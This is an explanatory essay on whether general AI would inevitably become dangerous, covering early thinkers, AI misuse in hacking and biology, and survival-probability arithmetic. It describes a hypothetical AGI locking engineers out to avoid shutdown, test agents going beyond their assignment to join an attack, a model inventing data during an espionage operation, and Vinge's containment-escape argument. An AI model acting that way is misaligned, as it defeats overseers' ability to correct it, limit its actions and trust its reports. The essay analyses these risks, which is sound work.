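# Would a capable general AI inevitably become dangerous?

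## The claim and the terms it uses

The sentence "AI will eventually become dangerous" can state three different claims, so two people can argue over it while each has a different one in mind. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, uses "artificial intelligence" (AI) broadly, for any artificial computational system that shows complex behaviour conducive to reaching goals, which includes both chess programs and chatbots. The long-running worry is mostly about a narrower category, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of intellectual work.

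The weak claim is that AI will be dangerous in some uses. The default claim is that general AI will itself become a threat unless people prevent it. The strong claim is that once general AI exists and keeps running, nothing can prevent it from eventually becoming a catastrophic threat.

### What would make each claim true or false

The weak claim is very easy to defend because a single harmful use of AI is enough to make it true. For example, one poisoner could get a working recipe from a chatbot.

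To illustrate the default claim, suppose a company trains an AGI to run a national electricity grid and scores it on hours of uninterrupted operation, without taking particular care over what it learns to pursue. The AGI learns that its score drops when engineers switch it off for maintenance, so it locks them out. The default claim is true if AGI generally turns out like this when nobody works to prevent it. It is false if an AGI built with ordinary commercial care, but no special effort at safety, keeps doing what its owners want for as long as they run it.

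Successful prevention does not count against the default claim. Engineers might keep such systems harmless for a thousand years through constant work, and the claim could still be true, just as dams fail when neglected even if every dam in the country is well maintained. A good safety record does not settle the matter until someone finds out whether that work produced it.

The strong claim would be true if, for example, every AGI's aims shifted slightly whenever it learned something new, no test could detect the shift, no correction could undo it, and the shifts added up until the system worked against people. It would be false if even one method kept an AGI harmless for as long as it ran. Because the claim is about an AGI that keeps running, shutting one down after ten harmless years would not refute it, and neither would never building one. Five hundred harmless years would not refute it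 either, since the claim sets no date (and "inevitable" has several senses over periods that long). Arguments for or against the claim therefore have to address mechanisms.

The weak claim can be true while the default claim is false. An AGI that did exactly what each user asked would give a doctor a medicine and a poisoner a poison. It would be dangerous in the poisoner's hands, but it would never become a threat of its own accord. The default claim can also be true while the strong claim is false. A steam boiler with no outlet builds up pressure until it bursts, but a safety valve prevents this. If some technique does for AGI what the valve does for the boiler, the danger is real but preventable.

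The strong claim does entail the default claim, because an outcome that nothing can prevent will also happen if nobody tries to prevent it. So the strong claim can never be more probable than the default claim. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives the default claim a probability of 60 per cent and thinks that, if it is true, there is a one in ten chance that no safeguard could hold forever. They should then give the strong claim 6 per cent. News that a chatbot helped a poisoner should change neither probability much. An argument from misuse to unavoidable catastrophe has to justify two steps, from misuse to the default claim and from the default claim to the strong claim.

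### The other terms

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. This is a much higher bar than AGI, and the difference matters because many arguments about losing control assume a system far more capable than the people overseeing it, which an AGI at roughly human level may not be. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vinge (1993) also distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-equivalent mind that runs very fast, from "strong superhumanity", which involves more than speed. He gave the example of a dog's mind running at very high speed, which might live through a thousand years without reaching a human insight.

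An agent is a system that chooses actions over time in pursuit of goals. A program that translates one sentence and stops is hardly an agent. The same program becomes one if someone gives it an email account and a web browser, tells it to organise a conference, and lets it keep acting until the job is finished. Having a goal in this sense doesn't require feelings or consciousness. A chess program has the goal of checkmate in that it picks moves that lead there. The definition of AGI does not mention agency, so an argument that AGI will pursue anything needs a further premise that AGI will be an agent.

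Alignment is the match between what an AI system pursues and what people intend it to pursue. An early proposal for teaching machines shows why the match can fail. Turing (1951), in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, proposed educating a machine with two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain, operated by a schoolmaster who knows no details of its inner workings. The machine would come to treat whatever regularly went with pleasure as desirable, and it would learn never to overlook signs of the schoolmaster's anger. It might learn to do its lessons, or it might learn only to keep the schoolmaster calm. Its behavior would look the same in either case until the schoolmaster made a mistake or left the room. Alignment also leaves open whose intentions count, so a system aligned with a poisoner would help with the poisoning.

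An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The second part covers futures in which people survive, such as a worldwide dictatorship that nobody can ever overthrow. A war that kills millions is not an existential catastrophe if the world recovers. It is harder to classify a future in which people live comfortably under machines that make all the important decisions, which some of the oldest writing on the subject describes.

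### Where the harm comes from

AI can be dangerous in three ways. People can use it to do harm, as when a fraudster fakes a video call from a victim's daughter. A system can do harm by acting on its own, as when it locks engineers out of the power grid. Harm can also come from many systems interacting. For example, a hundred firms might each give an AI agent the sensible instruction to sell when prices fall, and together the agents could crash the market without any firm intending it.

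These cases need different remedies. Better alignment would help with the grid but not with the fraudster, and it might not help with the market, since every agent there did what its owner intended. Müller adds that a technology always makes some uses easier, and therefore more frequent, so the designer shares responsibility with the user.

Real events can combine all of these. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, investigated a July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face and published its findings that August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*. About 1,200 OpenAI agents were taking part in a test of hacking ability. OpenAI had meant to isolate them, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. People had assigned the agents to hack, but the agents worked together to go beyond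 the test.

The default and strong claims are both about general AI "itself", which plainly includes a system acting on its own. Whether the term also includes a population of systems that are each harmless alone depends on who is using it, so anyone defending either claim should say whether it does.

### Four early versions, 1863 to 1993

Samuel Butler, Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Vernor Vinge all wrote early versions of the claim. None of these versions includes an argument that catastrophe is unavoidable, though Butler and Vinge did argue that machines would inevitably surpass people and displace them as the leading power on Earth.

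In June 1863 The Press printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by Butler, a young English writer in New Zealand, under the name "Cellarius". Butler argued that machines had advanced from the lever to the steamship Great Eastern while animals and plants barely changed, and that usefulness to man shaped machines as natural selection shapes living things. He wrote that people were also giving machines a self-regulating power that would one day serve the machines as intellect serves humans. He called the machines' supremacy "simply a question of time".

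Butler claimed that machine rule was inevitable, but he expected it to be kind. Man would be to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man, and probably better off than in his "present wild state". Machines would treat people well because they needed people to feed, repair and reproduce them. Butler weakened this reassurance by conceding that machines might one day reproduce without help. He then abruptly called for the destruction of every machine, and added that if this was impossible, the servitude had already begun. The letter is playful, and Butler took the analogy too far. If usefulness to people decides which machines survive, the process should favour machines that serve people. Butler's better point was that people can become dependent on machines that serve them well.

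Butler later worked the letter into his novel *Erewhon* (1872), as Osborne notes in *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise*. Turing cited the novel when he took up the idea in *Intelligent Machinery*, a talk for the BBC radio programme *The '51 Society*. Most of the talk defends the possibility of thinking machines. At the end, Turing assumed "for the sake of argument" that they could exist and asked what would follow. He said they would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", would not die, and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, so at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control".

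This is closest to the default claim, though Turing did not say the result would be bad. He made the forecast in a few sentences and did not argue that people would be unable to prevent the outcome. A machine that can outthink people also needs some reason to take control from them, and Turing did not give one. His scheme for teaching a machine includes a safeguard, which is that a mechanic who suspects a fault may return the machine to an earlier state and have the lessons repeated. Turing did not discuss whether this would still be possible once the machine had surpassed the mechanic.

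Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, proposed a way that machines could outstrip humans. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, finds the idea in Good's writing as early as 1959, but the famous statement is in a paper usually dated to 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, leaving human intelligence far behind.

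The word "unquestionably" is too strong. Good's premises imply that the machine could design a better one, but not how much better. If the first redesign adds ten points on some scale of ability and each later redesign adds half as much as the one before, the total gain stays below twenty points.

Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make, but only if it was "docile enough" to explain to them how they could control it. That proviso allows for the danger in the default claim, though Good did not say that the machine was likely to be undocile. He was hopeful, and *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Barrat complains in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that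 people who quote the explosion passage usually leave out both this opening and the proviso. Good's former assistant told Barrat that Good later changed his mind about the intelligence explosion.

Vinge first set out his version in a short column for the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. In the passage quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*, he predicts that people will soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that the world will then "pass far beyond our understanding". He called this point a singularity. He does not argue in the passage that the change must come, or say that it will do harm. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, excerpted by Elon University, he again said that things are "completely unknowable" beyond that point. Anyone who takes that literally cannot consistently predict either catastrophe or safety.

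In the 1993 paper, Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He allowed that it might be impossible, for instance if the brain has far more computing power than most people assume. But he argued that if it can happen, it will, because the economic and military advantage of every advance in automation is so great that forbidding such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

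He then argued that people could not contain the result. If you were locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than you, one of their days would last you about 2,700 years, and you would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set you free. He also argued that building rules into the machine would fail, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less able than its unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour the rivals.

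Of the four, Vinge came closest to the strong claim, and he gave arguments for it, but they do not establish it. His argument from competition depends on human rivalry, so it would no longer hold if the rivals could make and enforce an agreement. His analogy of the locked house assumes that the prisoner wants to get out. Whether an AI would want that depends on a separate thesis, instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different final goals have reason to seek the same means, such as survival and resources. Vinge also did not say that the outcome was fixed. He called extinction "one possibility" among several bad ones, and he thought that people still had the freedom to set the initial conditions.

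### Capable systems in late 2026

In the strong claim, "eventually" refers to how long general AI might keep running, and does not imply that capable systems are far away. METR estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled person needs. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this at 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025, though a later correction lowered METR's figures for recent models by up to a fifth. By May 2026, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gave only a lower bound of 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, because METR's tasks do not measure reliably beyond that. The laboratories also report that AI now does part of their research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude led 26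 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February, based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said that it had reached an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct that work, and *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, September 2026) reported that a person had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully.

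## Dangerous uses of AI

The weak claim, that some uses of AI will be dangerous, is already true. Spies and criminals have used AI systems to break into companies and government agencies. How much danger this adds is harder to say, because a system that helps an attacker can usually also help the defender.

Harmful and useful work often involve the same steps. A program that finds a flaw in a bank's software can help its user fix the flaw or exploit it to steal. OpenAI and a biosecurity start-up used GPT-5 to improve a standard procedure for copying DNA, raising its efficiency 79-fold. Biologists need that procedure to engineer proteins, but someone trying to make a dangerous virus might need it too. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but the wording of a request often doesn't reveal its purpose.

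### What makes a capability dangerous

The danger depends on what the system can do, who has access to it, how many of those people intend harm, and how well defenders use the same tools. A change in one of these factors can outweigh a change in another.

Suppose attackers try to break into a country's hospitals 1,000 times a year and succeed 100 times. A new AI model then doubles their chance of exploiting whatever flaws a hospital's software has. If the hospitals do nothing, break-ins rise to 200. If the hospitals get the model first and use it to repair half of their flaws, break-ins stay at 100, and if they repair three-quarters, break-ins fall to 50. The same model could therefore double break-ins or halve them, depending on how many flaws the hospitals repair. But if the model also makes hacking so easy that attempts triple, there would be 150 break-ins even with three-quarters of the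 flaws repaired.

Getting the model first therefore helps defenders a lot. The developer of a closed model runs it on its own servers and can choose its customers and watch what they do, whereas anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and strip out its safeguards. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, compared the two kinds on hacking tasks, two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI cautions that the result does not predict whether open models will match the latest jumps in ability, but if the gap holds, the hospitals would have less than a year to make their repairs.

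### Hacking

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its coding tool, Claude Code, to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group and confirms a handful of break-ins. Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from finding weaknesses to exploiting them. They disguised the work as legitimate security testing.

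The percentage comes from Anthropic's own records, so outsiders cannot easily check it. The operation also ran less smoothly than the percentage suggests. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, including passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic caught the group only because the attack ran through its service. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own computers, no AI company would have been monitoring the attack.

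Within a year, the same way of working had spread well beyond states. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A politically motivated hacker, several criminals and a state spy each ran campaigns against many victims, which a year earlier would have needed many skilled people. One Russian espionage operation automatically altered its tools whenever security products began to detect them, so each detection set the attackers back less. Anthropic separately analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse and concluded that technical skill no longer distinguished the high-risk attackers from the rest.

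Anthropic chose the cases in its September report because they were notable, so they do not show how common such attacks are. The company found no malicious hacking on Fable or Mythos, its most capable models, which have extra safeguards against it. That fits the idea that safeguards and restricted access work, though Anthropic can only count the misuse it notices.

Tests measure capability more cleanly because the tester controls the conditions. AISI built a simulated company network in which an attacker must complete 32 steps to take full control, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview finished all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps, and no earlier model had finished. AISI's *How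 fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and also solved a second simulated network, which no previous model had solved, in 3 of 10.

The simulation is easier than a real attack in some important ways. AISI gave the models access to the network at the start, nobody was defending it, and there was no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

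Progress has still been quick. AISI measures the length of a hacking task by the time an expert needs to complete it. In February 2026 it estimated that the length of task the best models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its November 2025 estimate of eight months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, although the estimates for the longest tasks are based on only six examples.

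OpenAI's ratings of its own models rose over the same period. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026), OpenAI treated a model as "High" in cybersecurity for the first time, as a precaution. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at "Critical", the top level of its scale. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026) that OpenAI restricted Astra's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers. The rating describes what the model can do, so it could reach the top level while hardly any potential attackers gained that ability.

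Defenders have made gains too. During a two-week exercise, AISI staff used advanced models to search a test copy of their research platform for mistakes in its setup. They found and fixed several, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. AISI also notes that defenders report large advances in finding flaws with recent models. Nobody has yet shown whether attackers or defenders gain more overall. The answer probably differs between organisations, since a large bank can put a team to work on its flaws as soon as a new model appears, while a small clinic may take months to install an existing fix.

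### Biology

In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026). It was unclear whether a beginner could turn such answers into successful laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. They gave 76 people access to the internet alone, and 77 access to the internet plus the leading large language models (LLMs, the technology behind chatbots) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without a teacher on five tasks that together model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence.

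On the main measure, completing the three core tasks, AI gave no detectable help. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The AI group did make more progress within the tasks, and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues also pooled the five tasks in an analysis that they had not planned in advance. It suggested that AI raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, but the 95 per cent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may instead have reduced success.

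Because so few people finished, the main result is weak evidence that AI makes no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8 per cent of the internet group to succeed. At the rate they saw, a trial of this size had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success. The models are also old by now. Most came out in the first half of 2025, and participants had GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst that advanced models could do.

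Whether a newer model would change the result depends on why the beginners failed. If they mostly lacked hands-on skill, better advice would not help them much, and both groups did rate YouTube as their most useful resource. But researchers at SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given wrong advice, according to a summary in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. Better models would make fewer of these errors, which would make it easier for beginners to succeed.

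AI already helps people a great deal with tasks they can do at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested beginners on difficult biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores. The study was small, with ten participants from outside science and engineering who worked both with and without AI, and another 47 with technical backgrounds who did only one or the other. The comparison with experts also favors the beginners, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Still, the contrast with the laboratory trial suggests that in 2025 much of the difficulty lay in turning written answers into working experiments.

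A trained biologist can recognise a wrong answer from an AI, so results from beginners may understate how much AI helps experts. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development" (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*, 2026). It is unclear from this wording what the scientists intended.

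In its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic sets that threshold itself, and its *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists a change to it, so the same model might fall below the threshold in one month and above it in another.

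Defence is slower in biology than in computing. A software company can send out a fix overnight, while a new vaccine takes months to develop and longer to deliver, so preventing an attack matters more in biology. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that RAND's researchers argue no single safeguard can prevent an attack. They recommend layers of safeguards that include restricting access to AI, screening the ingredients a weapon would need, and detecting misuse. Each layer has weaknesses. For example, AISI found in October 2026 that leaving dangerous material out of the training data worked for open-weight protein models, but that further training by a user might undo it.

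### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each strike. It is a hard case for the weak claim because a weapon that harms its target is working as intended. If an army's drone finds and destroys an enemy tank, the drone is aligned with the army and has made the army's soldiers safer. Whether it is "dangerous" depends on whose safety counts. If harm to an enemy is enough, the weak claim becomes true as soon as any army uses such a drone, but rifles are dangerous in the same sense, so the claim would not be specific to AI.

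One danger that autonomy may add to armed drones is error. If a drone mistakes an ambulance for a tank, its owners did not intend the result, and better engineering would make such mistakes rarer. If a government used the drones to attack its own civilians, however, better engineering would help the drones find more of them.

The safeguards that companies build into chatbots do not work for AI weapons, because a weapon that refused to harm anyone would be useless to its buyer. Protection has to come from rules about who may own and command such weapons, and from institutions strong enough to enforce those rules on governments. Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* argues more generally that governments will get AI systems for military and surveillance use, whatever limits companies place on their commercial products.

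Autonomous weapons could also remove a check on rulers, which is that soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd. A dictator with enough obedient machines would no longer need soldiers' consent. This danger would grow as the machines became more reliable, even if they had no aims of their own.

### From harmful uses to a threat to humanity

None of the documented cases came close to threatening humanity. The Russian operation, for instance, stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa. This was serious for the people affected, but the country continued to function.

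An argument that cases like this could lead to an existential catastrophe needs several more premises. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that the harm must spread on a large scale, attempts to stop it must fail, and the survivors must be unable to recover. They insist that each step needs its own evidence, because evidence for one step does not establish the next. Even an unprecedented disaster would not automatically cause extinction, since people live in many different places and circumstances and some could adapt.

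The risk of existential catastrophe by this route depends heavily on these premises. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is a 50 per cent chance that somebody uses AI in a major attack this century, a 20 per cent chance that such an attack spreads worldwide, a 20 per cent chance that defences then fail, and a 10 per cent chance that humanity never recovers. The overall risk would be 0.2 per cent. The later figures may be too low, though, because the failures are connected. An attack that spreads worldwide might disable the hospitals, power stations and governments needed for defence and recovery. If each of the last three steps had a 50 per cent chance, the overall risk would be about 6 per cent.

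The premises also vary in strength from one kind of misuse to another. A cyberattack can reach many systems at once if they run the same software, but a hospital with good backups can restore its records. A biological virus spreads without further effort by the attacker, and nobody can recall it. People therefore worry more about biological misuse than about hacking, although the evidence that AI helps attackers is much stronger for hacking. Autonomous weapons and surveillance might cause an existential catastrophe while killing relatively few people, if they kept a worldwide dictatorship in power permanently.

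A large rise in capability may produce a smaller rise in danger. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a hypothetical repeat of the laboratory trial, with AI making beginners five times as successful. They thought an outbreak caused by people would be twice as likely if this happened. Their forecast is a judgement about a hypothetical result, and most outbreaks fall far short of ending civilisation. But it illustrates how other conditions, such as the number of people who want to start an outbreak, can limit how much a gain in ability raises the danger.

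*Keep The Future Human* is more pessimistic, claiming that AGI could greatly increase the harm that terrorists and rogue states can do without giving anyone a matching ability to prevent it. This is too strong for hacking, since defenders are already using the same models to find and repair flaws. It is more plausible for biology, where an attacker could move faster than a vaccine programme. The essay also proposes three questions to ask about any risk: whether very capable AI would make the harm possible in a new way or on a new scale, whether anybody would benefit from causing it, and whether existing institutions would prevent it. These questions are sensible but omit whether humanity could recover. A wave of AI-assisted fraud could get the worst answer to all three and still leave humanity's prospects intact.

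Some people think that AI could do enormous harm, but that the main danger comes from its users. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, the technology journalist Franzen (2026) argues that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value humanity's existence. He adds that if one did turn hostile, people could fight back with other AI systems of similar power. He is much more worried that people will use AI to hurt and oppress one another.

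The record so far partly supports him, because people directed most of the serious attacks described here, though the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 went beyond what the agents' operators had asked for. His reasons for dismissing the other danger are weaker. In the first, he assumes that intelligence brings good values with it, but according to the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. In the second, he assumes that the defenders' systems would be about as capable as the hostile one and would stay loyal.

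Franzen could also be right that misuse is more likely but wrong about which danger deserves more attention. Suppose misuse is ten times as likely as an AI acting against people on its own, but a hundred times less likely to end in permanent catastrophe when it happens. An AI acting on its own would then pose ten times as much existential risk as misuse.

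## What "inevitable" means over long periods

A danger that is unlikely in any one year can become almost certain over thousands of years. If general AI carries some risk of catastrophe every year it runs, the total risk grows over time. This is the simplest argument for the strong claim, because it doesn't depend on how the catastrophe would happen. Whether it makes catastrophe inevitable depends on how the yearly risk changes and on what "inevitable" means.

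### Five senses of the word

An outcome is logically necessary if denying it involves a contradiction. If two AI systems each seek sole control of the same power grid, at least one will not get it, whatever anyone does. The strong claim is not true in this sense of "inevitable", because the idea of a very capable system that never harms anyone contains no contradiction.

An outcome can be physically inevitable without being logically necessary. For example, a data centre turns almost all the electricity it uses into heat, and no engineer can design one that doesn't. To show that catastrophe is inevitable in this sense, someone would have to identify a physical law that rules out an AGI that stays safe.

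An outcome can also have a probability of one given unlimited time. Someone who tosses a fair coin forever will get twenty heads in a row, even though an endless run of tails is logically and physically possible. The average wait is about two million tosses, so someone who tosses a coin for an afternoon will probably not get twenty heads in a row.

People also call an outcome inevitable when it will happen unless someone intervenes. A bath overflows if nobody turns off the tap, but anyone in the house can turn it off. The default claim is that AI would become dangerous in roughly this sense.

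Finally, an outcome may be certain only if some condition holds. A candle burns down if someone lights it and keeps it alight, but it can last for decades in a drawer. The strong claim is conditional in this way because it is about an AGI that people build and keep running.

Showing that an AGI would become dangerous if nobody intervened doesn't show that intervening is pointless. A running bath will overflow if nobody turns off the tap, but someone can still turn it off. The two claims about AGI are easy to confuse because "inevitable" can describe both.

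### How small risks add up

The argument from accumulated risk uses "inevitable" in the sense that involves unlimited time. The hazard rate is the chance that a catastrophe happens in a given year, if it has not happened before. If the rate is a constant p, the chance of surviving t years is (1 − p)^t. A rate of 0.1 per cent a year leaves about a 90 per cent chance of surviving for a century, 37 per cent for 1,000 years and 0.0045 per cent for 10,000 years. At any constant rate above zero, the chance of survival approaches zero over time.

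Catastrophe is not inevitable if the yearly risk falls quickly enough. Suppose the risk is 1 per cent in the first year and falls by a fiftieth each year, to 0.98 per cent, then about 0.96 per cent. The yearly risks never add up to more than 50 per cent (0.01 ÷ 0.02). When each risk is small, the chance of surviving them all is close to e^(−S), where S is their sum and e is about 2.718. The chance of permanent survival in this example is therefore about 61 per cent. In general, this chance is above zero if the yearly risks have a finite sum and no single year brings certain catastrophe.

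*What is existential security*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a similar example from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). At a constant risk of 1 per cent per century, humanity would last for 100 more centuries on average. If the risk started at 1 per cent but fell by a tenth each century, humanity would have a better than 90 per cent chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. Ord compares the total risk to a budget, of which each generation can use only a little.

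Even if the annual risk of catastrophe keeps falling, the probability that one eventually happens can still be one. Suppose the risk is 1 per cent in the first year, half of that in the second, a third of it in the third, and so on. The sum of these risks grows without limit, so catastrophe has a probability of one given unlimited time. But the sum grows so slowly that the chance of surviving for a million years is still about 87 per cent, and it would take about 7 × 10^29 years to fall to one half.

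Conversely, a constant annual risk can add up to a low total risk if time is limited. *What is existential security* gives the example of a risk of 1 in 100 trillion per year in a universe that stays habitable for another trillion years. The total risk over that period would be about 1 per cent.

The strong claim therefore holds only if the yearly risks add up without limit, or at least to a very large total within the time available, whatever people do to reduce them. Some risk could always remain without meeting this condition.

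### When the rate is unknown

Nobody knows the hazard rate for general AI, and treating the average of the possible rates as the true one underestimates the chance of long-term survival. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 0 per cent or 1 per cent a year. The chance of surviving for 1,000 years is then about 50 per cent, almost all of it from the case where the rate is zero, because survival is very unlikely at 1 per cent. Using the average rate of 0.5 per cent would give a chance of only 0.7 per cent.

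Each year without a catastrophe is also evidence that the yearly risk is low. Someone might begin by thinking that a yearly risk of zero and one of 1 per cent are equally likely. After a century without catastrophe, they should think it 73 per cent likely that the risk is zero, and after 500 years more than 99 per cent likely. Their estimate of the yearly risk would fall even though the true risk had never changed. This does not help much today, because nobody has centuries of experience with AGI.

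The table compares these patterns. The figures are chances of survival.

| Yearly risk | 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years | Unlimited time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.0045% | 0% |
| Constant 0.5% | 61% | 0.7% | almost 0% | 0% |
| Even chance of 0% or 1% | 68% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1%, falling by 2% of itself each year | 65% | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| 1% divided by the number of the year | 95% | 93% | 91% | 0% |

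An even chance that the annual risk is 0 or 1 per cent is an extreme example, because a risk of exactly zero is hard to believe. If the lower risk were 0.001 per cent, the chance of surviving for 1,000 years would still be about 50 per cent, but the chance of surviving for a million years would be about 0.002 per cent. Over very long periods, survival depends most on whether the risk keeps falling.

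The same reasoning applies to published estimates of extinction risk. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, an essay on how much the distant future should count, discusses a rate of 0.1 per cent a year used by the economist Nicholas Stern. Another economist, Yew-Kwang Ng, thinks this is at least ten times too high. If rates of 0.1 and 0.01 per cent are equally credible, the chance of surviving for 10,000 years is about 18 per cent. Calculating it from the average of the two rates would give only 0.4 per cent. The essay also quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of lasting a billion years.

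People can at least look to the past to judge natural dangers. In a Future of Life Institute interview on *The Precipice*, Ord argues that natural risks must be low because humanity has survived them for about 2,000 centuries. If the natural risk had been a constant 0.1 per cent a year, surviving that long would have been almost impossible. But only survivors can look back, so they will find a record of survival even if they were extraordinarily lucky.

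Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, tried to get round this by using the age of the Earth. They reasoned that if cosmic disasters often sterilised planets, intelligent species would usually find themselves on planets that formed early, whereas the Earth formed fairly late. They concluded that such disasters strike a habitable planet at most about once in a billion years. *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* objects that if disasters come at a constant rate, as Tegmark and Bostrom assume, a planet's chance of surviving for a given time does not depend on when it formed, so the rate cannot be inferred from the Earth's age. AGI has no historical record, so any estimate of its hazard rate has to come from an argument about what would keep the risk high or bring it down.

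### Whether high risk is temporary

Ord thinks that today's high level of existential risk cannot last. In a passage reproduced in *Ord on the precipice that faces us*, he writes that humanity's power has grown much faster than its wisdom and calls the situation "unsustainable". He expects that over the next few centuries humanity will either act to protect itself or, in all likelihood, lose its potential for ever, and either outcome would end the period of high risk.

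He gives several reasons why the risk could fall. Some precautions protect many later centuries as well as the present one. An institution that monitors dangerous technology, for example, might keep working long after its founders have died, so a constant amount of effort could produce a falling risk. There may also be a limited number of dangerous technologies to discover. If humanity discovered them all, it would stop adding new risks and could concentrate on managing the old ones.

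Rethink Priorities' *Charting the precipice* describes the "time of perils" hypothesis that risk is high now but will fall to very low levels if humanity gets through the dangerous period. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts this. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), he mainly examines how valuable it is to reduce existential risk, starting with a model in which the risk is the same, r, in every century. Humanity can then expect to survive (1 − r)/r more centuries, which is four if r is 20 per cent and almost a thousand if r is 0.1 per cent. Preventing a catastrophe this century therefore gains little if every later century is just as dangerous.

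Thorstad concludes that if the present risk is very high, reducing it is enormously valuable only if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is very low. In his model, if the risk is 20 per cent a century for two centuries and 0.1 per cent a century after that, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about as much as 16 extra centuries of human life. If the dangerous period lasts fifty centuries instead, the same cut is worth a tenth of a century.

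The length of the dangerous period also matters, because catastrophe can be almost certain even if the risk eventually falls to zero. If the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent a century, humanity has a 64 per cent chance of getting through two dangerous centuries, 11 per cent for ten, and about 0.001 per cent for fifty.

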